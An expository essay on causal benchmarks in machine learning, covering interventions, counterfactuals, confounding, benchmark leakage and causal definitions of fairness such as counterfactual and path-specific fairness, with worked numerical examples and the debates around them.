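# Causal benchmarks for the interpretability, robustness, bias and fairness of machine learning systems

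## What makes a benchmark causal

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right, but a causal benchmark measures how the model's behaviour would change if one factor changed and everything else stayed the same. Researchers use causal benchmarks to study bias, fairness, robustness and interpretability. The methods come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes cause and effect from correlation.

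A common fairness check shows why causal benchmarks are needed, because a result that looks like discrimination can have different causes. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to predict which patients will fall ill, and its error rate is 16 percent for one group of patients and 34 percent for another. The classifier uses only a blood test. In both groups, patients with a normal result have a 10 percent risk of illness, and those with an abnormal result have a 60 percent risk. The best possible classifier predicts "healthy" after a normal result and "ill" after an abnormal one, so it is wrong for 10 percent of patients with a normal result and 40 percent of those with an abnormal one. If one in five patients in the first group has an abnormal result, and four in five in the second, the error rates are exactly 16 and 34 percent, even though group membership played no part. Yet similar error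 rates could also arise if the groups had the same mix of test results and the test predicted illness less well in the second group.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine six ways groups can differ, and a perfectly fitted model does not guarantee equal average performance in any of them. They propose reweighting the whole population so that its mix of blood tests (or whatever the model uses) matches the group's, then comparing the model's performance on the two. In the hospital example, the reweighted population has the same 34 percent error rate as the second group, so that group's gap disappears. On US census data, the recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in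 public health insurance.

Even a badly fitted model can pass the check if it ignores group membership. A gap that remains after reweighting does not prove that group membership is responsible, because the groups may differ in something nobody recorded. To draw a causal conclusion, the investigator has to state how the data came about.

### Equations, graphs and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Three equations describe the grill:

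- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done); the other inputs are 1 or 0. A structural causal model is a set of equations like these, one per variable, each stating how the variable depends on its causes. Such models usually also include background noise to represent everything the modeller left out. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so it shows which variables depend on which but not the exact form of the dependence.

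An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. To represent do(Flame = 1), one replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. If the knob was at high, the meat now comes out rare instead of well done, but the knob is still at high. Someone who saw a low flame on a working grill, without intervening, would have concluded that the knob was at low. Randomised trials use this difference between observing and intervening. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who does.

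A counterfactual is what would have happened in one particular case had a variable been different and the background noise the same. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes it in three steps. Suppose the model is Y = 2X + U, where U is noise, and in one case X = 1 and Y = 5.

1. Abduction: infer the noise. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. Action: set X to 2.
3. Prediction: recompute Y with the inferred noise. 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

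*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that leaving out a step means answering a less demanding question. Without the action step, one only predicts from what one has seen. Without abduction, one predicts what an intervention does to cases in general. For example, if the noise averages zero, setting X to 2 gives an average Y of 4. The answer of 7 is specific to this case, where the noise is unusually high.

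A counterfactual answer also depends much more on the equation. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the noise enters the model. Suppose the noise in the example is symmetric around zero, and is added when X = 1 but subtracted when X = 2. An experiment that sets X and records Y once per case would find the same distribution of results as before, so it could not distinguish the two models. But the counterfactual answer is now 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 7. Pearl gives a medical version of the problem. No trial can measure what fraction of the patients who recovered under treatment would have failed to recover without it, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

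An investigator can run a model on an input, change one word, and run it again with the same random seed, and so observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a patient. Much of the appeal of causal benchmarks comes from this. However, rerunning the model can't show what a job applicant's CV would have contained had the applicant been born a different sex, because that is a counterfactual about the world rather than the model.

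### Confounding, mediation and spurious correlation

Two variables in an evaluation can correlate for different reasons, and the right analysis depends on the reason. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) offers three small causal graphs as templates.

Confounding is the case of a known common cause. Suppose a company offers several language models and compares them by the ratings in its usage logs. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that the same traits of a user can influence both which model the user picks and how the user judges the output. If experts prefer one model and are also harsh graders, that model looks worse than it is. When the log records the confounder S, and no other common cause is at work, one can compare the models within each type of user and then average over the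 types. This is the adjustment formula that Pearl gives:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

Here X is the model, Y is the rating and s is a type of user. If the log doesn't record the relevant trait, the formula can't be used. Jin and Syrgkanis instead combine a small experiment, which overrides the choice of model at random, with a simulator that replays candidate models on stored contexts. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to recover the models' causal values. The large log only reduces the noise in the estimates.

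A mediator is a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. For example, adding a step to a word problem makes the arithmetic harder and the prompt longer. If accuracy falls, some of the fall may be an indirect effect, which passes through the prompt's length, and the rest is a direct effect, which does not. In Pearl's definition, the direct effect is the change in accuracy from adding the step while holding the length at what it would have been without the step. The indirect effect is the change from leaving the step out but setting the length to what it would have been with the step. Whether to hold the mediator fixed depends on the question. To measure the total effect of the extra step, one should let the length vary, whereas someone comparing models from logs always has to account for the confounder.

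Leeb and colleagues reserve "spurious correlation" for the case where neither variable causes the other and the common cause is unknown or too complicated to model. In a collection of film reviews, for example, one actor's name might appear mostly in favourable reviews. The name does not make a review favourable, but a model trained on the collection may learn to rely on it, and the name would then affect the model's output. An investigator can detect this by swapping the name and checking whether the output changes. Testing on similar reviews would not reveal it, however many were used.

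### Benchmark flaws as causal problems

Leeb and colleagues argue that evaluating a model's reasoning is causal inference, whether or not the evaluator admits it. In one of their examples, a gangster has to collect $10,000 in protection money at about $800 per shop, needs ten minutes per shop, starts at half past four and wants to eat before seven. A chatbot answered that the round would take 200 minutes and that dinner before seven was therefore possible. But 200 minutes after half past four is ten to eight. The gangster actually needs to visit thirteen shops, which takes roughly 130 minutes, so the final "yes" is right, and a benchmark that checks only final answers would mark the response correct. A score alone cannot show that a model reasons well, because that claim means that the right features of the problem produced the right answer.

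They make the same argument about benchmark flaws generally. Shortcuts, leakage, bias and sensitivity all involve some factor other than the intended one influencing the score, though researchers write about them as separate problems. Much of what researchers do to address these problems, such as masking, ablation and perturbation, is also intervention, though they don't call it that.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a tool-use benchmark on which two frontier models from different laboratories both averaged 97.5, while a rule-based script containing no language model scored 96.8. Replacing the model with a script is an intervention on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, yet it lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

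Leakage of test material into training data is another case. Audits usually look for overlap between the two, which can show that a model was trained on a question but not how much this raised its score. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the increase directly, using 2,048 four-choice programming tasks whose correct answers each depended on an arbitrary private fact. For each model and programming domain, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of add-on weights), giving each the facts for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter that was given its fact and one from an adapter that was not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, from close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and nearly all of the gain remained when the tasks were paraphrased. I wouldn't apply those numbers to a real leaderboard, where a capable model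 can answer questions that were not in its training data.

The longest example in Leeb and colleagues is about arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J-6B, an open language model with a public training corpus, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each number occurs in the corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 35.9 percent, but it was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of first operands than for the least frequent tenth.

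Leeb and colleagues draw three graphs for this finding. In the first and simplest, frequency is a confounder because it influences both which numbers appear in the test and how well the model handles them. The second describes a hypothetical team that ignores the training corpus and samples numbers uniformly. The team would find that the model does worse on some numbers and might attribute this to a property called "difficulty". The correlation between difficulty and accuracy would be spurious, since the rules of multiplication are the same for every number. In the third graph, frequency does not affect accuracy, and the two correlate through some unknown common cause. One candidate is roundness, since numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text and easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues state that they are not making a causal claim, and their data cannot rule out the third graph.

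Settling this requires changing the frequencies. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so for a related task in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small language models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Ordinary text mentions a few countries very often and most countries rarely. Models trained on it went through an early phase of picking whichever country they had seen more often, which in this example is France, with about three times as many mentions as Brazil. When the researchers resampled the text so that countries appeared about equally often, this phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also evened out the practice questions mixed into the training data.

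So frequency causes errors of this kind, at least early in training and for comparisons like these. Extending the result to multiplication is an argument by analogy. Chan and colleagues also found that, even late in training, models did better on pairs where the correct answer was the more frequent country. That comparison is observational because it does not vary the training data, and such pairs may be easier for other reasons.

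The episode supports the claim by Leeb and colleagues that a causal model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, only plausible and consistent with the available data. All three arithmetic graphs are crude, but the disagreement between them still showed which experiment was worth running. The claim is less convincing when the graph determines the verdict instead of suggesting the next experiment, as often happens in work on fairness.

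### Four properties as causal questions

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, simulate a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Age group is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. In their graph, age affects readmission through laboratory values, which they count as a legitimate path. It also affects readmission directly and through type of insurance, which they count as a proxy, and they consider both of these paths unfair. Hospitals differ in policies that affect readmission and in artefacts in the recorded data that have no effect on it.

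The four properties become four questions about this model:

- Bias: would the prediction change if the patient's age group were different?
- Fairness: if so, by which routes? A change that passes through laboratory values may be acceptable where one that passes through insurance is not. (Counterfactual fairness is one formal version of this question.)
- Robustness: does the prediction hold when something irrelevant changes, such as the artefacts at a new hospital? A difference of this sort between training data and later data is a distribution shift.
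- Interpretability: if an explanation credits the laboratory values, does changing those values actually move the prediction? Benchmarks of concept effects test explanations in this way.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that goals like these conflict because each requires the model to stay the same under a different set of changes. In their simulation, a penalty on the difference between the two age groups' average predictions weakened the laboratory route as well as the insurance route. Accuracy dropped, and the artefacts accounted for more of the remaining variation in the predictions. A model restricted by the causal graph to laboratory values and hospital did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method trained on many simulated hospitals was more robust.

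The scores deserve little weight. The explainability measure is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory values and hospital, so a model with no other inputs automatically gets a perfect score, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. Their fairness measure is sensitivity to insurance, which is zero for any model without insurance as an input. Only the graph-based model received the hospital as an explicit input. The reasoning about routes still holds. A penalty on the overall difference between age groups cannot exempt the legitimate route because it does not identify that route. The graph does identify it, but a wrong graph will protect the wrong route, and Binkyte and colleagues call this the main limitation of building causal graphs into models.

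*CausalFlip* (2026) and *ACED-Bench* (2026) test whether language models can reason about causes or gather causal evidence. By contrast, in a causal benchmark of fairness or robustness, the investigator does the causal reasoning, so the benchmark works equally well on a model that does not represent causes, such as a logistic regression.

### What the investigator controls

An investigator who uses recorded decisions, such as past loans or diagnoses, has no control over how the data arose. Any causal conclusion therefore depends on an assumed causal graph and on the record containing the right variables. With a shifted test set, the investigator can choose cases so that a spurious feature no longer accompanies the label it used to predict, but does not alter the cases themselves.

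Editing or generating inputs lets an investigator control a single factor. The investigator builds matched pairs of inputs that are meant to differ only in that factor, but they may differ in other ways too. For example, changing the first name on a CV can suggest a different social class as well as a different sex. An investigator can also set values inside a network directly and observe the output, but has to establish separately what those values represent. Chan and colleagues, and Singh, intervened on the training data, which meant training new models or adapters for each condition. This is practical for a model with 163 million parameters, but rarely for the large systems whose behaviour people most want to explain.

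## Fairness defined by causal effects

### What group statistics leave out

Most fairness metrics compare rates between groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0), where A is the protected attribute and D = 1 means that the person is selected. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so both groups must have the same chance of selection among people who would do well, and likewise among people who would do badly. An auditor can compute both metrics from a table of groups, decisions and outcomes, but very different causal processes can produce the same table.

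Suppose a haulage firm hires everyone who has a certain licence, which 60 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0 have. A retailer hires by lottery, with a 60 percent chance for members of group 1 and 30 percent for group 0. Half of each group would do either job well, regardless of whether they have the licence or win the lottery. Both firms therefore reject 40 percent of the good candidates in group 1 and 70 percent of those in group 0. Their selection rates and error rates are identical, but only the retailer uses group membership to decide whom to hire.

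Recording who holds a licence would distinguish the two firms, but it would not show why fewer members of group 0 hold one. Membership itself may have kept them out of training courses, or the courses may run mainly in regions where group 1 lives. If nobody recorded the region, both explanations can fit the data equally well, however many applicants there are. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) makes the general point that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. That distinction often matters in law. US and EU law separate disparate treatment, the use of the protected attribute in the decision, from disparate impact, harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the business needs it.

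The standard real example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Both comparisons are correct, so whether Berkeley treated women unfairly depends on whether a difference that arises through the choice of department counts as unfair.

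### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write X for everything recorded about the person apart from the protected attribute, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction the person would have received had the attribute been a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a, a′ and y,

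P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, who in fact has A = a and X = x. The right-hand side is a counterfactual, computed by Pearl's three steps, so X may change along with the attribute. This differs from comparing two people of different groups who have the same X.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more likely to crash. For a version with numbers, let A = 1 for that group, let U be aggressiveness, and suppose that

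- taste for red cars: X = A + U
- accident cost: Y = 2U

If A and U are independent and have equal variance, the best linear prediction from X alone rises by 1 for each unit of X. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 would then raise the premium by 1, though the driver is no more dangerous. A regression on both X and A instead gives 2X − 2A, which equals 2U and does not change with race. In this model, the unfairness therefore comes from hiding the driver's race from the insurer. This result depends on the graph, because the same regression would no longer be fair if race also affected accidents directly.

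A predictor satisfies the definition if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Few recorded variables qualify when the attribute is race or sex, so Kusner and colleagues also allow predictors that use estimates of the background noise. They tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, and assuming that race and sex affect both. One of their fair predictors uses an estimate of a hidden variable called "knowledge", which they assume is independent of race and sex. The other predicts each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted values.

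| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| All recorded features | 0.873 |
| All except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Left-over part of each score | 0.918 |
| Estimated "knowledge" | 0.929 |

Fairness reduced accuracy somewhat on these figures, but accuracy was measured against the actual first-year grade, which is itself assumed to be biased. To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the "knowledge" model was true, used it to generate students with altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. The predictions shifted when race was altered but barely changed when sex was, because the fitted model contained only a weak link from sex to the two scores. This check is a small causal benchmark whose reference effects come entirely from the assumed model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such models in general cannot be falsified, even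 by experiments on every variable.

### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected attribute, including effects that many people would accept. If sex influences the choice of department and the department influences admission, a system that treats men and women identically within every department still violates counterfactual fairness. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues suggest an exception for cases like Berkeley admissions, if one regards the choice of department as the applicant's own.

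Path-specific fairness makes the exception general. The investigator draws the causal graph, marks the set of paths Π that are unfair, and changes the protected attribute along those paths only. Writing D_Π(a′) for the resulting decision, and W for whichever characteristics define the people in question, the requirement is

E[D_Π(a′) | W] = E[D | W]

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. In the paper's causal graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect the test score both through the applicant's preparation and through other means, such as access to test coaching. Suppose the college considers only the second route unfair. To compute the counterfactual, one changes race, recalculates the applicant's opportunities, and uses them to recalculate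 the test score while leaving preparation at its actual value. The college then makes its decision using the new score and the applicant's actual race. A college could therefore use race directly in an affirmative action policy and still satisfy the fairness criterion.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, show that most earlier causal definitions differ only in which paths they include and which people they average over. With all paths and the whole population, the result is the total effect of the attribute. With all paths but only people who share every recorded characteristic, it is counterfactual fairness. With only the arrow from the attribute to the decision, it is direct discrimination. Some of these quantities take different values in models that fit the recorded data equally well, and Wu and colleagues then compute the narrowest possible range instead of a single number.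 (Estimating these quantities from recorded decisions raises problems of its own.)

### Splitting a gap into its parts

An observed gap between two groups can contain a direct effect, an indirect effect through a mediator, and a spurious part that membership does not cause. Let D(a, M(a′)) be the decision when the decision maker sees group a but the mediator M takes the value it would have had in group a′. Then:

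- Observed gap = P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)
- Total effect = P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(D = 1 | do(A = 0))
- Spurious part = observed gap − total effect
- Direct effect = P(D(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(D(0, M(0)) = 1)
- Indirect effect = P(D(0, M(1)) = 1) − P(D(0, M(0)) = 1)

For example, suppose an employer selects each applicant with probability

0.2 + 0.1A + 0.4M + 0.2R

M is 1 if the applicant has a particular qualification. Group membership affects who obtains it, so 80 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0 have it. R is 1 if the applicant lives in the employer's home region, which is true of 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0. Region correlates with group because of where the applicants' grandparents settled, not because membership causes anyone to live there. Region has no effect on qualifications.

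The selection rate is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.74 in group 1 and 0.2 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.44 in group 0, so the observed gap is 0.30. If the groups are equally large, 40 percent of all applicants live in the home region, and an intervention on membership would not change that figure. Setting everyone's membership to 1 would give a selection rate of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.70, and setting it to 0 would give 0.48. The total effect is therefore 0.22, and the remaining 0.08 of the observed gap is spurious. Of the total effect, 0.10 is direct and 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12 passes through the qualification.

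The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the formula contains no interactions. If the employer also gives a bonus of 0.1 to qualified members of group 1, the total effect rises to 0.30, while the direct effect becomes 0.15 and the indirect effect stays at 0.12. The remaining 0.03 appears only when membership and the qualification change together, and an analyst can assign it to either the direct or the indirect effect, or report it separately. Any percentage of "direct discrimination" that a benchmark reports depends on this choice.

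Even in the simple version, the decomposition does not determine how much of the gap is unfair. The four people in the table below agree on every number in the example.

| What the person considers unfair | Unfair part of the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Only the direct use of group membership | 0.10 |
| Direct use and the preference for local applicants | 0.18 |
| Everything that group membership causes | 0.22 |
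| Any difference in selection rates | 0.30 |

Someone who thinks the job requires the qualification will favour one of the first two rows, but anyone who thinks group 0 never had a fair chance to obtain it will want a row with at least 0.22. Counterfactual fairness corresponds to the third row, which excludes the preference for local applicants even if the employer adopted it to keep group 0 out. Causal analysis can show that such a preference accounts for 0.08, but whether to tolerate it is a moral or legal question.

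The example also shows why Kusner and colleagues insist on fairness for individuals instead of on average. The employer could reduce the total effect to zero by replacing the 0.1 advantage for group 1 with a penalty of 0.12. Assume that belonging to group 1 never prevents anyone from having the qualification. Then 30 percent of applicants would have the qualification if they belonged to group 1 but not otherwise, and for them the effect of membership is 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. For the other 70 percent, the effect is −0.12. These effects average to zero, but membership still affects every applicant.

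A penalty of 0.20 would equalise the selection rates, but a member of group 1 would then have a chance of selection 20 percentage points lower than a member of group 0 with the same qualification and region. Plečko and Bareinboim similarly prove that forcing the observed gap to zero when training a model is almost never enough to make the causal measures small.

### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to equal selection rates?

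Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal part of counterfactual fairness adds very little. They claim to prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. If they are right, an auditor could skip the causal graph and compare selection rates. Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither implication holds in general.

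The theorem that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity rests on one assumption, that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. If changing a person's group does not change their distribution of predictions, it does not change the average distribution across people either. Since the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, the actual groups must receive the same distribution of predictions.

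Silva accepts the argument for graphs in which the protected attribute is connected to the predictor's inputs only through its own effects. The employer example has a different kind of graph. A rule that hired exactly the applicants from the home region would be counterfactually fair, because membership does not affect region, yet it would hire 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. Rosenblatt and Witter write that no causal model they know of in this literature has arrows into the protected attribute, and Silva answers that the examples were kept simple to introduce a new idea. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to demographic parity either.

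The converse fails for a different reason. Suppose exam scores have a mean of 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A predictor that reports how many standard deviations each applicant is above or below their group's mean satisfies demographic parity. An applicant from group 0 who scores 60 receives +1. The value that applicant would have received as a member of group 1 depends on the correlation ρ between the scores the same person would get in the two groups. If ρ is 1, the applicant would have scored 70 and again received +1, so the predictor is fair. If ρ is 0, the applicant's score would have been a random draw from group 1's scores, and the expected value of the prediction would have been 0. No experiment can reveal ρ, for the same reason as in Pearl's medical example.

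Rosenblatt and Witter's proof avoids this difficulty by declaring the predictor's output to be the background variable. In the resulting causal model, changing the group cannot change the output. Rosenblatt and Witter say explicitly that they consider someone who has only a predictor and can choose the causal model, and they cite Nilforoshan and colleagues for the fact that the implication can fail once the model is specified. Silva calls this use of the output a reification, meaning that it treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause of the exam score.

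Silva has the stronger argument about measurement. A benchmark should score a predictor against what would really have happened to people, and an auditor who may choose any causal model afterwards can pass any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Still, Rosenblatt and Witter are right about much applied work, which assumes from the outset that the background variables are independent. Under that assumption, a predictor with unequal selection rates cannot be counterfactually fair, and the rates are easy to check. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for Berkeley, assuming that nothing confounds sex with the other variables. The gap between the admission rates of 44 and 35 percent then violates counterfactual fairness if it is not due to chance, whatever happened inside the departments.

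Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, describe a world in which group criteria and causal criteria agree. In that world, the protected attribute has no causes within the causal model and no effect on the outcome. A model trained there satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (positive predictions are right equally often in both groups). Equal error rates and predictive parity ordinarily conflict unless the groups have the same success rate or the predictions are perfect, but they agree here because both groups have the same success rate. Leininger and colleagues justify the equal rates by assuming that all differences between groups in real data come from past discrimination and biased data collection. Someone who doubts this assumption for a particular outcome has no reason to accept their corrected data as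 the standard.

### Fair policies that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan and colleagues examine what happens when a decision maker adopts a causal criterion as a rule. They imagine a college with a fixed number of places, and officials who value each admitted applicant by the formula

chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group)

The officials differ only in λ, a number of zero or more that expresses how much they care about diversity. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfies each of several causal criteria. For every one of those policies, they found an alternative that admitted no more applicants but produced more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group, so officials would prefer the alternative whatever their λ.

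Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is typical. An efficient policy, for these officials, admits everyone above a cut-off that may differ between the groups. Counterfactual equalized odds, a causal relative of equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Equalizing the rates among those who would graduate ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. With both cut-offs fixed, the rates among applicants who would not graduate can match only by coincidence. Using arguments of this kind, they show that, for almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy this criterion or path-specific fairness are inefficient in the same sense. The result does not hold in general for the weakest criterion they study, but it does hold in common cases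 such as their college example.

Counterfactual fairness had the most drastic consequence in the simulation, because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability. The proof starts with the kind of applicant most likely to be admitted. Counterfactual fairness requires this applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people the applicant might have been in the other group. If the applicant might have had any test score there, that average includes everyone in the other group, so it can equal the maximum only if they all have the maximum chance. The chance of everyone else in the first group must also equal an average over the other group, so it is the maximum too. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race did not affect age, it could admit by age but still not by test score.

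These results don't show that causal criteria leave every group worse off. When the number of places is fixed, a policy that admits more students from the underrepresented group admits fewer from the other, whose members may well prefer the lottery. The theorem covers officials who care about graduation and diversity but not about how the college reaches its decisions, so it excludes anyone who thinks it wrong for race to influence admission along certain causal paths, whatever the outcome. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove an analogous result for non-causal equalized odds, so inefficiency is no reason to prefer that criterion to its causal counterpart.

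The lottery also depends on uncertainty about what the applicant would have scored. If changing race moved every score by the same constant, a college could set two cut-offs separated by that constant and be counterfactually fair. This is the case ρ = 1 in the exam example, and the law school predictor that uses the left-over part of each score relies on the same assumption. The general inefficiency theorem doesn't cover this case, because its conditions rule out counterfactual scores that determine each other exactly. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such exact relationships would be rare, which is plausible. But then the practical consequences of counterfactual fairness depend on a correlation that nobody can measure.

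Silva would object that counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions, and that a college can add other considerations, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it turns predictions into decisions. Silva takes another criticism more seriously. A lender might approve a business owner based on a counterfactually fair score, even though customers' prejudice makes the business more likely to fail. If it failed, the owner would be left with the debt. Silva answers that governments, charities and banks should carry more of that risk, which cannot be achieved through a fairness metric.

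### Whether anyone can change race and hold the rest fixed

All the definitions so far assume that "had this person belonged to another group" has a definite meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this for sex and race. They dispute modularity, the assumption that one can change one arrow of a causal graph without changing the others. Attributing the employer's 0.10 and 0.12 to separate mechanisms depended on this assumption.

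Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with religion. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", to belief in the resurrection and to belief in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that one could set attendance to "Saturday service at a synagogue" for all Catholics without changing Catholicism or its other effects. This is absurd, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. The relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms. Individual Catholics can skip Mass, but their claim is about the category, and the arrows in a causal graph are supposed to describe how categories behave in general.

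They make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley admissions case. In the usual graph, sex affects the choice of department, and the direct effect of sex on admission is what would remain if men and women applied to the same departments. But they think the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what being a man or a woman means in this society. If that expectation disappeared, "sex" would mean something else, and there is no reason to expect admissions officers to respond to it as they do now.

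An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, acts irrationally and unkindly. But few would call this discrimination in the sense that matters for race or sex, since nothing else in society depends on earlobes. The same rejection would look much worse if people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and towards the humanities. The "indirect effects" therefore help to explain why the direct effect is objectionable, and an analysis that leaves them out loses the reason for concern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category, but they do not yet derive from them a quantity that a benchmark could score.

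Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion and add that comparisons with "similar" people or possible worlds are vague. For example, the claim that Nora would have received a loan if she had not been Latina can be true or false depending on whether one assumes that the other Nora grew up in the same neighbourhood, went to the same school and earns the same salary. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state these assumptions and the value judgements behind them.

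They also describe counterfactual fairness as assuming that everything else about the person stays the same. That is not quite accurate, because Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the protected attribute does not affect. The objection still holds, however, because one has to sort a person's characteristics into effects of race and things independent of race, and characteristics that are part of race, if there are any, fit neither category.

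How much this criticism weakens a benchmark depends on what its results are taken to show. Anyone can change the sex stated on an application and record whether a model's score changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not dispute this, but they dispute that the result shows "the effect of sex". A 2020 essay in Phenomenal World makes a related criticism of social science that measures discrimination as the part of a racial gap that remains after accounting for housing, education and health. It argues that however careful their statistics, researchers still have to answer normative and theoretical questions about what discrimination is.

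### What the replies save and give up

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each possible alone though perhaps not all together, and they call it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. Silva more bluntly describes the argument that race is too complex to have effects as a zombie. Their reply preserves the natural thought that race harms people's chances. But it doesn't specify which interventions the shorthand covers, so two investigators who list different ones could obtain different effects from the same data.

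Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, define the treatment as somebody's perception of a trait rather than the trait itself. An experimenter cannot assign a race to a defendant, but can vary what a decision maker believes the defendant's race to be. The treatment occurs at the moment of perception, so everything settled earlier counts as background. An analyst can then adjust for the defendant's record without worrying that it is itself an effect of the treatment. Audits that change only the name on a CV apply the same principle, using the name to signal race.

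A drawback is that the definition treats all earlier disadvantage as background too. In the employer example, changing the perceived group of each applicant would recover the direct effect of 0.10 but not the 0.12 that passes through the qualification, because each applicant would keep the qualification they already had. A model that never receives a signal of race would pass such a test, even if it relied heavily on a qualification that one group had little chance to obtain. The definition also fits decision makers who perceive people one at a time better than it fits a school system or a housing market, where much of the disadvantage arises.

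Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. They recommend two designs. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, much as Greiner and Rubin would. The other compares members of the same group who differ in some element that could be changed. In the employer example, one could compare members of group 0 with and without the qualification and find that its effect is 0.4. Combining this with the difference between the groups in how many people hold the qualification recovers the 0.12 that a test of perception misses, without having to imagine an applicant changing groups.

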